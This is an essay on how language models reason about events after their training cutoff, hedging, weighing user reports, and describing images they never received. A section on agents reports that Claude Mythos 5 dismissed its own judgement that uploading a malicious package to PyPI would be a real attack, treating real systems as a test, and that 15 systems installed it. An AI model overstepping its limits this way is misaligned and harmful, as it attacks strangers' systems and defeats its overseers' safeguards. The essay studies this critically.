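Models may also have learned to write about the past with certainty. People who write about a finished election normally know who won and say so flatly, so the training text has many confident sentences about past events and few careful estimates. Whether this makes models overconfident about settled facts is an open question. Researchers could test it by asking a model the same question twice, once dated before the event and once dated after it, and comparing the probabilities it gives.

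### Claims that are almost certainly true

The instruction "neither confirms nor denies" works well for a claim such as that a minister resigned in September. The model has no evidence of its own about the event, so it would only be repeating the user if it confirmed the claim, and making something up if it denied it. The instruction works less well for claims that follow from what the model already knows.

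Astronomers calculated long ago that a total solar eclipse would cross Spain on August 12, 2026. If a user says in December that it took place, a model with a June cutoff and no search tool can't check. Anthropic's instruction, read literally, requires Claude to withhold confirmation, although the only real doubt is whether clouds spoiled the view. The claim that Brazil voted in October is still very likely true, though a little less certain because a country can postpone an election. In both cases, a noncommittal reply suggests doubt that the model has no reason to hold.

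An informed person from June would give a better answer, saying that yes, the eclipse was due that day, without pretending to have read about it. A model can do the same and separate what it can infer from what it can't. For example, it can say that Brazil was due to vote on October 4 and presumably did, but that it can't infer who won.

There is a good argument for keeping the stricter rule, because a model can badly misjudge how likely a news event is. When ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro in January, the event would have looked very improbable to anyone relying on old data. A rule that lets the model judge by probability could bring such denials back. But confirming a scheduled eclipse is less risky than denying a surprising event. The confirmation relies on a calculation that no later news could change, while the denial relies on the model not having heard of the event, which is not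 evidence about anything after the cutoff. Developers could therefore let models confirm events that follow from firm schedules or physical laws and keep the ban on denial for ordinary news.

Information in the prompt is another exception. In June 2026, after the training data of Claude Opus 5 ended, Anthropic suspended access to two other models because of export controls. Willison (2026) quotes the system prompt of Opus 5, in which Anthropic describes the suspension and asks the model to confirm it "accurately and matter-of-factly" if a user brings it up. The model can't verify the event from memory or by search, but the prompt is a reliable source. The model needs good evidence, which can come from sources other than web search.

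### Why "will probably win" misleads

After election day, "Lula will probably win" can be a reasonable estimate, but the future tense misleadingly implies that the vote hasn't happened yet. A Brazilian living abroad might look up how to register, and a company might postpone a decision to wait for a result it could look up today. The word "probably" also seems to suggest that the outcome is still open, when it is settled and only the model and people who haven't seen the news are uncertain about it.

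When a model doesn't know the result of a past event, its answer needs to say how old its evidence is, as in "From what I knew in June, I would have given Lula a slightly better than even chance. The vote is over, and I don't have the result." "Lula probably won" correctly puts the vote in the past, but a reader may think that the model has seen a partial count or an exit poll.

Other common phrases cause similar trouble, mostly because they describe the world when they should describe the model.

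| Phrase in December | What a reader may conclude | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The winner has not been announced" | Officials are still counting | "I don't have the result" |
| "It is unclear who won" | The count is too close or in dispute | "I don't know who won" |
| "There is no evidence that she resigned" | Somebody has looked for evidence | "My information ends in June, and I can't look this up" |
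| "As of my last update" | The information may be days old | "As of June 2026" |

The answer "it is unclear who won" is especially easy to misread for the Brazilian election because Bolsonaro disputed the result. A user could take it as a report on his challenge to the count.

### One reply in four versions

Suppose a user asks on December 5, "Who won Brazil's presidential runoff, and by how much?" The model's data ends in June, the system prompt gives the date, and no search tool is available. The table shows four possible replies.

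| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Confabulated | "Flávio Bolsonaro won the runoff on October 25 with 52.3 percent of the vote, ahead of Lula with 47.7 percent." |
| Denying | "Brazil's presidential runoff has not taken place yet. It is scheduled for October 25, 2026, so there is no winner at this point." |
| Over-hedged | "As an AI, I may have outdated or incomplete information. Elections are complex, and results can change or be disputed. Lula may have won, but another candidate may have won instead. Please consult reliable sources and treat this answer with caution." |
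| Good | "The runoff was due on October 25, so the vote should be over, but my information ends in June and I don't have the result. Brazil's electoral court publishes the official count." |

The confabulated reply is the most dangerous because it looks like a correct one. It has the right date, real candidates and percentages that add up to 100, but the winner and the figures are wrong.

The denying reply also gives the correct scheduled date, but a model that had compared that date with December 5 could not have written the rest of the reply. A reader who trusts this reply has no reason to check the news, so the error may last longer than a wrong name would.

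A grader looking for false statements would find none in the over-hedged reply, but the reply doesn't tell the user whether the vote has taken place. The opening warning that the model "may have outdated or incomplete information" is too weak, because the model has no information about the result at all. "Lula may have won" is uninformative because the same could be said of any candidate on the ballot.

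The good reply is shorter and more definite than the over-hedged one. It states what the model can work out from the calendar, exactly what is missing and why, and which source has the answer. The word "should" allows for a postponement. If the user then asks for a guess, the model can give an estimate and its basis.

### How readers understand hedges

Even a carefully chosen hedge can mean something different to the reader than to the writer. Sherman Kent, who worked on intelligence estimates at the CIA, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

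Readers also tend to interpret verbal probabilities as closer to 50 percent than the writer intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found this when they surveyed people in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, gives its phrases fixed meanings, such as at least 90 percent for "very likely". Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase.

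This counts against OpenAI's default of avoiding percentages, at least when the estimate matters. A user told that Brazil "very likely" held its election on time may infer more doubt than the model's estimate warrants. The default still has some merit, because a chat full of percentages would be tiresome, and a figure such as 57 percent implies a precision that the model rarely has. A phrase such as "roughly nine in ten" conveys the estimate more clearly than "very likely" without implying that precision.

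Whether a hedge is in the first person may also matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately themselves, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The study tested doubtful medical answers, not events after a training cutoff. For settled facts, first-person wording has the further advantage of being true, since the outcome is clear to anyone who has read the news.

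Hedges help most when they match the model's confidence. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read models' default explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations raised their trust even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

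A warning attached to every answer doesn't help the reader decide which ones to check. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are outdated. If all 100 carry the same warning, each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the reader has to check all of them or none. If the model instead warns about only 20 answers, including 9 of the outdated ones, an answer with a warning has a 45 percent chance of being wrong, and an answer without one has about a 1 percent chance. The reader can then find 9 of the 10 errors by checking 20 answers.

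General warnings can also lower trust in accurate information. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) showed people news headlines, and first gave some of them a general warning about misleading articles on social media. The warning made both false and true headlines seem less accurate. Labels on individual false headlines did not have this side effect. The study did not test chatbot answers, but a standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" resembles the general warning, and a note beside one doubtful name resembles the label.

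Users also find needless caveats irritating. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends, citing user feedback. Training for such a change could also remove useful warnings, since a reader's annoyance doesn't show whether a caveat was useful.

Placing caveats carefully can make an answer more cautious without making it much longer. Suppose about three names in a table of twenty heads of government may be outdated. A note at the bottom that "some names may have changed" makes the reader check all twenty. If the model's information ends in June and it knows the electoral calendar, it can give that date once, above the table, and mark the countries that were due to vote later. It will still miss a sudden resignation, but the reader will know which names to check first.

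## Answering a user who reports an event the model has never seen

Users sometimes report events from after a model's training data ends, and some of these reports are false. Suppose a model without search has training data that ends in June. In December, one user asks it what Lula's re-election will mean for Brazilian interest rates, and another asks why Flávio Bolsonaro won the runoff. The first user is right about who won, but the model can't tell that from its training data. If it rejects both claims, it denies a real election result, and if it accepts both, it helps the second user explain a victory that never happened.

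A pasted article about an unfamiliar event poses the same problem, since it may be real or forged. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture shows the harm of too much doubt, but a model will repeat any hoax it is told if it believes every user. The model has to judge how much a particular report should change its estimate of whether the event happened.

### Updating on a question

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds, where 1 to 1,000 means that a claim is a thousand times as likely to be false as true. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

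odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a user writes in December that the main bridge in their city collapsed in September and asks for another way across the river. The model's training data describes the bridge but doesn't mention a collapse. The figures that follow are illustrative.

Large bridges seldom fall down, so the odds that this one has collapsed since June start at 1 to 1,000. But people also seldom ask for a way around a bridge that is still standing. If the question is 500 times likelier after a collapse than without one, the odds become

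1/1,000 × 500 = 1/2

which is a probability of about 33 percent. The user then pastes two news articles about the collapse. The articles may be forgeries, or describe a different bridge, but suppose they are 20 times likelier to appear if the bridge did collapse:

1/2 × 20 = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of about 91 percent.

Counting messages gives the same result. Imagine 1,001 cities, each with one main bridge, and a collapse in only one of them. In that city, 500 people tell the model their bridge has collapsed and ask for another route. In each of the other 1,000 cities, one person sends the same message by mistake or as a joke. A third of the 1,500 messages are correct. If 100 of the 500 people paste articles, and 10 of the other 1,000 do, then 100 of the 110 messages with articles are correct.

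| What the model has | Odds | Probability | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message yet | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | None, since there is no reason to mention a collapse |
| The question | 1 to 2 | 33% | "I have no record of a collapse, but my information ends in June. The tunnel north of the bridge also crosses the river. The city's traffic office lists current closures." |
| The question and two articles | 10 to 1 | 91% | "According to the articles you pasted, the bridge collapsed on September 14. The tunnel is the nearest other crossing." |
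| Also a notice from the traffic office, found by search and 100 times likelier after a collapse | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | "The bridge collapsed on September 14. The traffic office recommends the tunnel." |

Given only the user's question, the collapse probably didn't happen, but a flat denial would be wrong one time in three. The model can help without settling the matter by suggesting the tunnel, which gets the user across the river either way. If it has a search tool, it should use it at this point.

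Once the articles arrive, a denial would be wrong ten times out of eleven. The model can work from the articles and name them as its source, without vouching for them from its own knowledge. This is also a sensible reading of Anthropic's instruction to neither confirm nor deny claims that Claude can't verify. An answer based on the articles is enough for someone choosing a route to work, but an engineer who wants to cite the collapse in a safety report should wait for the official notice.

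### Hoaxes, elections and fixed facts

The factor of 500 depends on people having little reason to ask about a collapse that didn't happen. If a fake picture of the ruined bridge has circulated for years, many people will ask about it whether or not the bridge is standing, and they will find articles on websites that repeat the hoax, so both likelihood ratios shrink towards 1. For other claims, the conclusion depends on the starting odds.

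| Claim | Odds at the start | Ratio for the question | Ratio for articles | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge collapsed | 1 to 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 91% |
| The bridge collapsed, and the model knows of a hoax about it | 1 to 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Lula won the 2026 runoff | 55 to 45 | 10 | No articles | 92% |
| Bolsonaro won the 2026 runoff | 45 to 55 | 10 | No articles | 89% |
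| Lula lost the 2022 election | 1 to 10 million | 500 | 20 | 0.1% |

If a false story about the bridge collapsing has circulated before, the AI can say so and add that it knows of no real collapse. It still shouldn't promise that the bridge is open, because an earlier hoax doesn't rule out a real collapse now.

The claim about 2022 contradicts a fact that nothing since June could have changed. The evidence that made the bridge's collapse likely leaves this claim with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. The model should therefore correct the user politely, without mentioning its training cutoff. A warning that its information may be out of date would suggest that the winner in 2022 could have changed.

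The two runoff rows show a drawback of the rule. A model that follows it will tend to believe whichever user it talks to, including the one who is wrong. If the ratios are realistic, Bayes' rule ensures only that claims rated at 90 percent turn out true about 90 percent of the time. The model should therefore mark the claim as the user's, for example by starting its answer with "If Bolsonaro won, as you say". This gives a mistaken user a reason to check without making the answer less useful to a user who is right.

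Multiplying the ratios also requires that the ratio for the articles compare only people who have already asked the question. A second article that copies the first adds almost no evidence, so five reports that all rest on one anonymous post provide about as much evidence as the post alone.

A model can also misuse a low starting probability. A particular bridge is unlikely to collapse, but so many unlikely events are possible that some will happen. If 2,000 independent events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the months after a model's cutoff, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. The model should therefore expect those months to contain news it would have found hard to believe.

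### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 model through early access on November 17, 2025, the day before its release. The model's training data ran through 2024, and BusinessGhana reports that when Karpathy told it the year was 2025, it refused to accept the date and suspected a trick. He offered press reports, pictures and search results as proof, but the model called them AI-generated fakes and described "dead giveaways" in the pictures.

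Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google Search tool. With search on, the model found the current date and confirmed headlines he had shown it, including ones about Warren Buffett's investment in Alphabet and a delay to the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It wrote that its "internal clock was wrong" and apologised for "gaslighting" him.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the model made two mistakes. It started with long odds against a date in 2025, when it should have assumed that the date was later than its training data. It also assumed an opponent who could fake any document. If a trickster would produce the same articles that the real world would, each article has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no number of them can change the odds. The model even counted real evidence against the true date, because it treated ordinary details as signs of forgery.

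In the model's defence, Karpathy suspected he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, which may have supported the wrong year. People also forge screenshots, and a model without search can't check them. But doubts about the images didn't justify doubting the date. The model could have said that it couldn't verify the images but that 2025 was still the likely year.

Search helped Karpathy, perhaps because a user can doctor a screenshot more easily than search results, but it doesn't always help. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), Jeff Kaufman published parts of the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote before its answers in February 2026, when it was using search. He asked who led the US Department of War, and the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it had noted that the search results were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which suggested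 "alternate reality or satire".

Kaufman's other questions produced similar reasoning. When asked about the leading language models, Gemini classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as "fictional projections". When asked about the vice president hosting a podcast from the White House, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was testing it. The prompt gave the correct date, February 12, 2026, but the model took this as further evidence of a test, so putting the date in the prompt could not have solved the problem.

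According to Kaufman, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer but used a lot of time and tokens to get there. One of his examples suggests a worse problem. When he asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered whether the system clock was wrong, then planned to write a "future forecast" as if it were current news, using scheduled events it had found. A model that works this way could report that a cancelled event took place.

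On the forum LessWrong, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, described a less visible failure. She asked Gemini 3 to edit her nonfiction. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, but in its reasoning the model placed the real world in 2023 or 2024, doubted that GPT-5 existed and concluded that it had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario". It then returned the edits she wanted, with no hint of this conclusion.

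Here the disbelief affects the work even though the reply looks normal. The model's reasoning listed flow, clarity and internal consistency as the aims of the edit, which would suit a short story. An editor of nonfiction also has to consider whether the statements are true. A model that treats the events as invented has no reason to point out a wrong release date or a misquoted score, and a writer who sees only the edits may assume it checked for such mistakes.

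These accounts come from three people who noticed something odd about one generation of models, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. Blair suspects that too much training on test-like tasks caused the behaviour. She also reports that the model often estimated a more than 99 percent chance that it was in a simulated environment, and that searching to find out often made it more certain.

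### Agents that take the real world for a test

An *agent* is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as by running programs or sending messages. If a chat model treats the present as fictional, it usually just writes a strange sentence or wastes a minute of the user's time. An agent that does the same may delete files or spend money on the assumption that nobody will be affected.

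Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes agents that made this mistake. The company had told its models that they were in a simulated hacking exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code, and 15 real systems installed it.

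Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern. One argument was that it didn't recognise the authorities behind the security certificates, which were in fact genuine. Another was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment. Gemini 3 made the same inference about Kaufman's prompt.

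In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of how the models had treated the evidence. Researchers showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 run, without the rest of the run, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1 percent of its steps. It assigned the evidence to the simulation in 72 percent and ignored the question of whether it was real in 27 percent.

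The comparison is slightly unequal because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could skip it. A fairer comparison comes from another incident, in which an internal research model deliberated for a long stretch of its run about whether the internet it could reach was real. It counted 31 percent of its observations as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy counted 66 percent of the same observations.

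Dates play a small part in the September assessment. The research model considered whether it was inside a "future-dated" replica of the world. When asked in a replay how likely its target was to be real, Mythos 5 included a "simulated clock" among its reasons for doubt. In a later test with simulated scenarios, a model argued that certificates on the real internet would carry dates in 2025, which it took to be the true year. Anthropic's explanation is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Anthropic found no single origin for this in training and doesn't single out date disbelief as a cause.

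A model that expected the present to be later than its training data would have had one less reason to go ahead, but it might have found others. In one experiment, researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target was or might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

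An agent's correct estimate of whether its surroundings are real is useful only if the agent acts on it. In the replay where Mythos 5 mentioned the clock, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent and carried on. Even a 1 percent chance of attacking a stranger's computer is too high when the alternative is failing an exercise. The tunnel was a good recommendation because it worked whether or not the bridge had collapsed. An agent that is unsure whether its surroundings are real can also look for actions that do no harm in either case, such as stopping or asking the person in charge.

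### The case for doubting the user

Gemini 3's suspicion was misplaced, but people do try to pass off false stories as news. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as whether an event had happened. The other assumed the event had happened and asked why. In mid-July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

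On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR counted mixed answers as failures. In one, Meta AI said a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The magazine had published no such story, and the claim came from a video that imitated it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. The political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they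 make up for the paragraphs before them.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, using a narrower definition of failure. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often. The AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the links did.

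Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. A working paper by Wack also found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is the case described in the hoax row of the table. Five search results from one propaganda network may look like five independent reports, but they give the model little evidence.

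Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first objection is fair when estimating how often ordinary users receive propaganda, but it matters less when testing whether a chatbot can resist a false claim.

The test also used only false stories, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. ChatGPT's denial of the Maduro raid would have looked like a success if the raid had been a hoax. The results therefore measure how well chatbots with search reject false reports, but not how readily they accept true ones.

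Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found errors in both directions. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking, usually just before publishing their article, and asked again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. In most of these, a model accepted something false or misidentified a picture. For example, several models took an AI-generated image of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight for a real photograph.

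In four of the 39 entries on Full Fact's list, an AI model denied something real. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its article. Grok denied that the party Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

The fourth denial also came from Grok and concerned Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor of New York in January 2026. Full Fact asked Grok whether the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned Mamdani from the country. Grok correctly said no, but accepted a false report that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected the quotation but then denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York.

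The list can't show which kind of error is more common in general. Full Fact chose claims that were already under suspicion, most of which were false, so the models had few chances to deny something true. It also didn't report how many answers were right. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the developers' interface, which differs from what most people see, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images or videos. A model that can't open a link has to guess what the picture shows, which may explain some of the stranger answers, such as ChatGPT's description of a supposed political rally as a car boot sale.

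Earlier results from NewsGuard suggest that making a chatbot more willing to answer can also make it more credulous. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate at which chatbots spread false claims doubled between August 2024 and September 2025. Over that period, developers had made them decline fewer questions and given them web access. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also exposed them to more false material.

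Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, includes a test of whether models reject false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary by hugobowne, Mythos Preview rejected them 80.0 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0 percent and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7 percent. Anthropic had made the test harder, so the scores can't be compared with those in earlier system cards. As in NPR's test, a model could score well by doubting everything, so a higher score is an improvement only if the model also accepts true premises it has never seen.

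### When the user insists

When the model doubts a user's report, the user will often repeat it, sometimes angrily. Repetition is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people repeat themselves whether they are right, mistaken or lying. If the model put the chance of a bridge collapse at 33 percent after the first message, and the user then writes "It did collapse!", the estimate should stay at about 33 percent. The name of the road that the police closed, or a link to the traffic office, is much stronger evidence, because someone who made the story up is less likely to have it.

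Models resist plain pressure fairly well. On MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes is false, hugobowne gives an honesty rate of 95.4 percent for Mythos Preview and 90.3 percent for Opus 4.6. But MASK covers cases where the model already has a belief. A model with no information about September has no such belief about the bridge, and if it insisted "it didn't happen" against every objection, it would repeat Gemini 3's mistake with Karpathy.

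Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better response if the user asks it to recheck the sources and summarise them. A model can treat a user's objection the same way, as a request to look at the evidence again rather than as insistence on an answer. It can reread the pasted article, compare the article's date with the event's claimed date and run another search if it has the tool, then change its answer only if it finds something new.

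## Missing files, unseen images and private facts

A user asks a model, "Who won at my polling place?" and attaches a photograph of the official results sheet, but the upload fails and the model receives only the question. The figures on the sheet are settled, and the user could read them out in seconds.

Many requests depend on a *missing input*, such as a photograph that was never attached, a spreadsheet that is still on the user's computer, or the output of a command that nobody ran. Leading models have often described pictures that nobody sent, although checking whether a picture is there looks easier than reasoning about an event after the training cutoff.

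### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Phantom-0 to measure this in *Mirage*. It has 200 questions about pictures but doesn't include the pictures. The questions cover 20 categories, from chest X-rays to birds and licence plates, with ten questions in each. The researchers sent them to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with no hint that anything was missing.

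They call a reply a *mirage* if it describes an absent image without any sign of doubt, which makes it a confabulation about a missing input. On average across the categories, the models produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time. The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

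Developers who test models on images often add a line such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," which made the problem worse. With this line, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. The instruction is meant to keep a model close to the evidence, but it also implies that there is some. A line falsely stating that there was one attachment also raised the rates sharply. The models reported missing images more often in the companies' own apps than through the developer interface, but the false attachment line removed this advantage.

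The rates depend on an automatic grader, GPT-5, which counted a reply as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or showed any doubt. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gave the same instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with human labels. The smaller model caught 96 percent of the real mirages, but only 48 percent of the replies it flagged were mirages. Some of the false flags were probably replies that correctly described a wrong image, which can't happen in Phantom-0. Even so, the true rates on Phantom-0 may be somewhat lower than the published ones.

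### What scores on medical images measure

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that did not exist, 200 times for each of five kinds. It often answered "normal", but it named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could be told they have cancer. Falsely reporting that an image is normal may be worse. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported that a nonexistent chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality.

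High scores on medical benchmarks do not rule out such failures. The researchers tested four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images, and divided each score without images by the score with them. This ratio averaged 70 to 80 percent and tended to be highest on the medical benchmarks.

This ratio overstates what the models can work out from the text, because guessing alone scores points. The radiology test in the study consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50 percent. If a model scores 75 percent with the images, guessing would give it a ratio of 67 percent. The paper also states that every model scored more points without the images than the images added, but its own counts contradict this. On a microscopy benchmark called MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32 percent without images and 69 percent with them, so the images added 37 points.

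In another experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions it had not seen, it beat the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. This shows that a model can score high on this benchmark without looking at an X-ray, though it doesn't show that the larger models use the same patterns.

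To repair existing benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues propose *B-Clean*, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. In their trial with three models, only 23 to 26 percent of the questions remained. The filter also removes good questions, because if three models guess at random among five options, at least one is right 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, of the time. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent, below the 20 percent expected from chance. One likely reason is that the filter keeps only questions that the model guessed wrong from the text. The researchers advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part.

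Admitting that the image is missing can also lower a model's score. When GPT-5.1 was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks tested than it did without these instructions. A developer who selects models by such scores would favour a model that answers as if it could see the image.

### Why guessing the image costs nothing in training

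Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train *vision-language models*, which take both images and text. Each training example has an image, a question and the correct answer. The *loss*, which training tries to reduce, is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The paper compares the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it. Their average losses differ by

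H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

Here *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds for someone who already knows the question.

A model gains less from using an image when the answers are more predictable without it. Suppose the training data includes many questions about whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the image always settles the answer. If half the answers are yes, the image adds 1 bit of information, so a model that ignores it incurs a large penalty. If 90 percent are yes, the image adds only 0.47 bits, and at 99 percent it adds 0.08.

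This explains why a model might neglect an image it has, but the cause is simpler when the image is missing. The training data almost never includes a question without its image, so nothing the model does in that situation can raise its loss. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model answers as though it had the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the images models invent show so much disease.

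This account rests on the assumption that the model tends to fill in a likely image, but one experiment supports the claim about training data. Researchers further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, only on questions with the right image. Its rate of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images rose from 45 to 96 percent.

### Training with blank and wrong images

The remedy is to add the missing cases to the training data. In Ahmed and colleagues' method, *TIDE*, the model first learns to match questions with the right images. Training then pairs each question with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind, and one from another field. The model should answer as usual for the right image and refuse for the other three.

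The researchers applied TIDE to ten open models in 15 training runs. When the image was blank or wrong, the models gave unsupported answers to 45–88 percent of the questions before training and 3–18 percent afterwards. The table shows the averages for four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers, black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported answers, image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
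| Unsupported answers, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Needless refusals, right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The hardest case is still a wrong image of the same kind as the right one. To detect that a chest X-ray belongs with a question about a different patient, a model has to compare the details of the image with the question.

General training in refusal did not work. When the researchers trained on unanswerable questions about the right images instead of on blank and wrong images, the rate of unsupported answers was 77 percent, higher than before training. So a model that has learned to say "I don't know" to hard questions may still describe a photograph it never received.

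Whether the training is worth the needless refusals depends on how often images go missing. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests arrive with a black image and the rest with the right one. At the rates in the table, training prevents about 73 invented answers and causes about 1,200 needless refusals, or 16 for each invented answer prevented. That may be acceptable for diagnosing a mole, but not for naming a houseplant. The runs also varied widely. In one run on another model, InternVL3-8B, unsupported answers fell to 3 percent but needless refusals rose to 44 percent.

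Prompting takes less effort than training but is less precise. Instructing the untrained Qwen model to abstain when necessary reduced unsupported answers to 7 percent, but the model then refused 38 percent of the questions that had the right image.

### Signs inside the model

A developer could also try to detect mirages from a model's internal activity. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to do this in two open models. They used replies to questions that came with an image, because a model can ignore an image it has been given. They then compared each reply with the model's reply to the same question without the image. They labelled the original reply mirage-like if the second gave the same answer in nearly the same words, and not mirage-like if the model now said it could not answer or needed to see the image.

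To keep the classifiers from relying on the topic, the researchers paired rephrased versions of the same question that had led to different labels. A classifier that looked at one reply at a time was right 57 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, where guessing would score 50 percent. One that used the difference between paired replies reached 71 to 97 percent. An app normally has only one reply to judge, so the lower range is more realistic. The labels are also imperfect, since an image can confirm what the model would have guessed without it.

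Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages occur because the model answers from patterns in the text, and others because it builds a false image internally. They base this on differences in results between benchmarks and leave the causal test to future work. They found no signal in the parts of the models that first process the image, so if a false image exists, it probably forms later. When Ahmed and colleagues used these probes to filter a model's replies, 13 percent of the blank and wrong images still got an unsupported answer, compared with 6 percent after training on such images.

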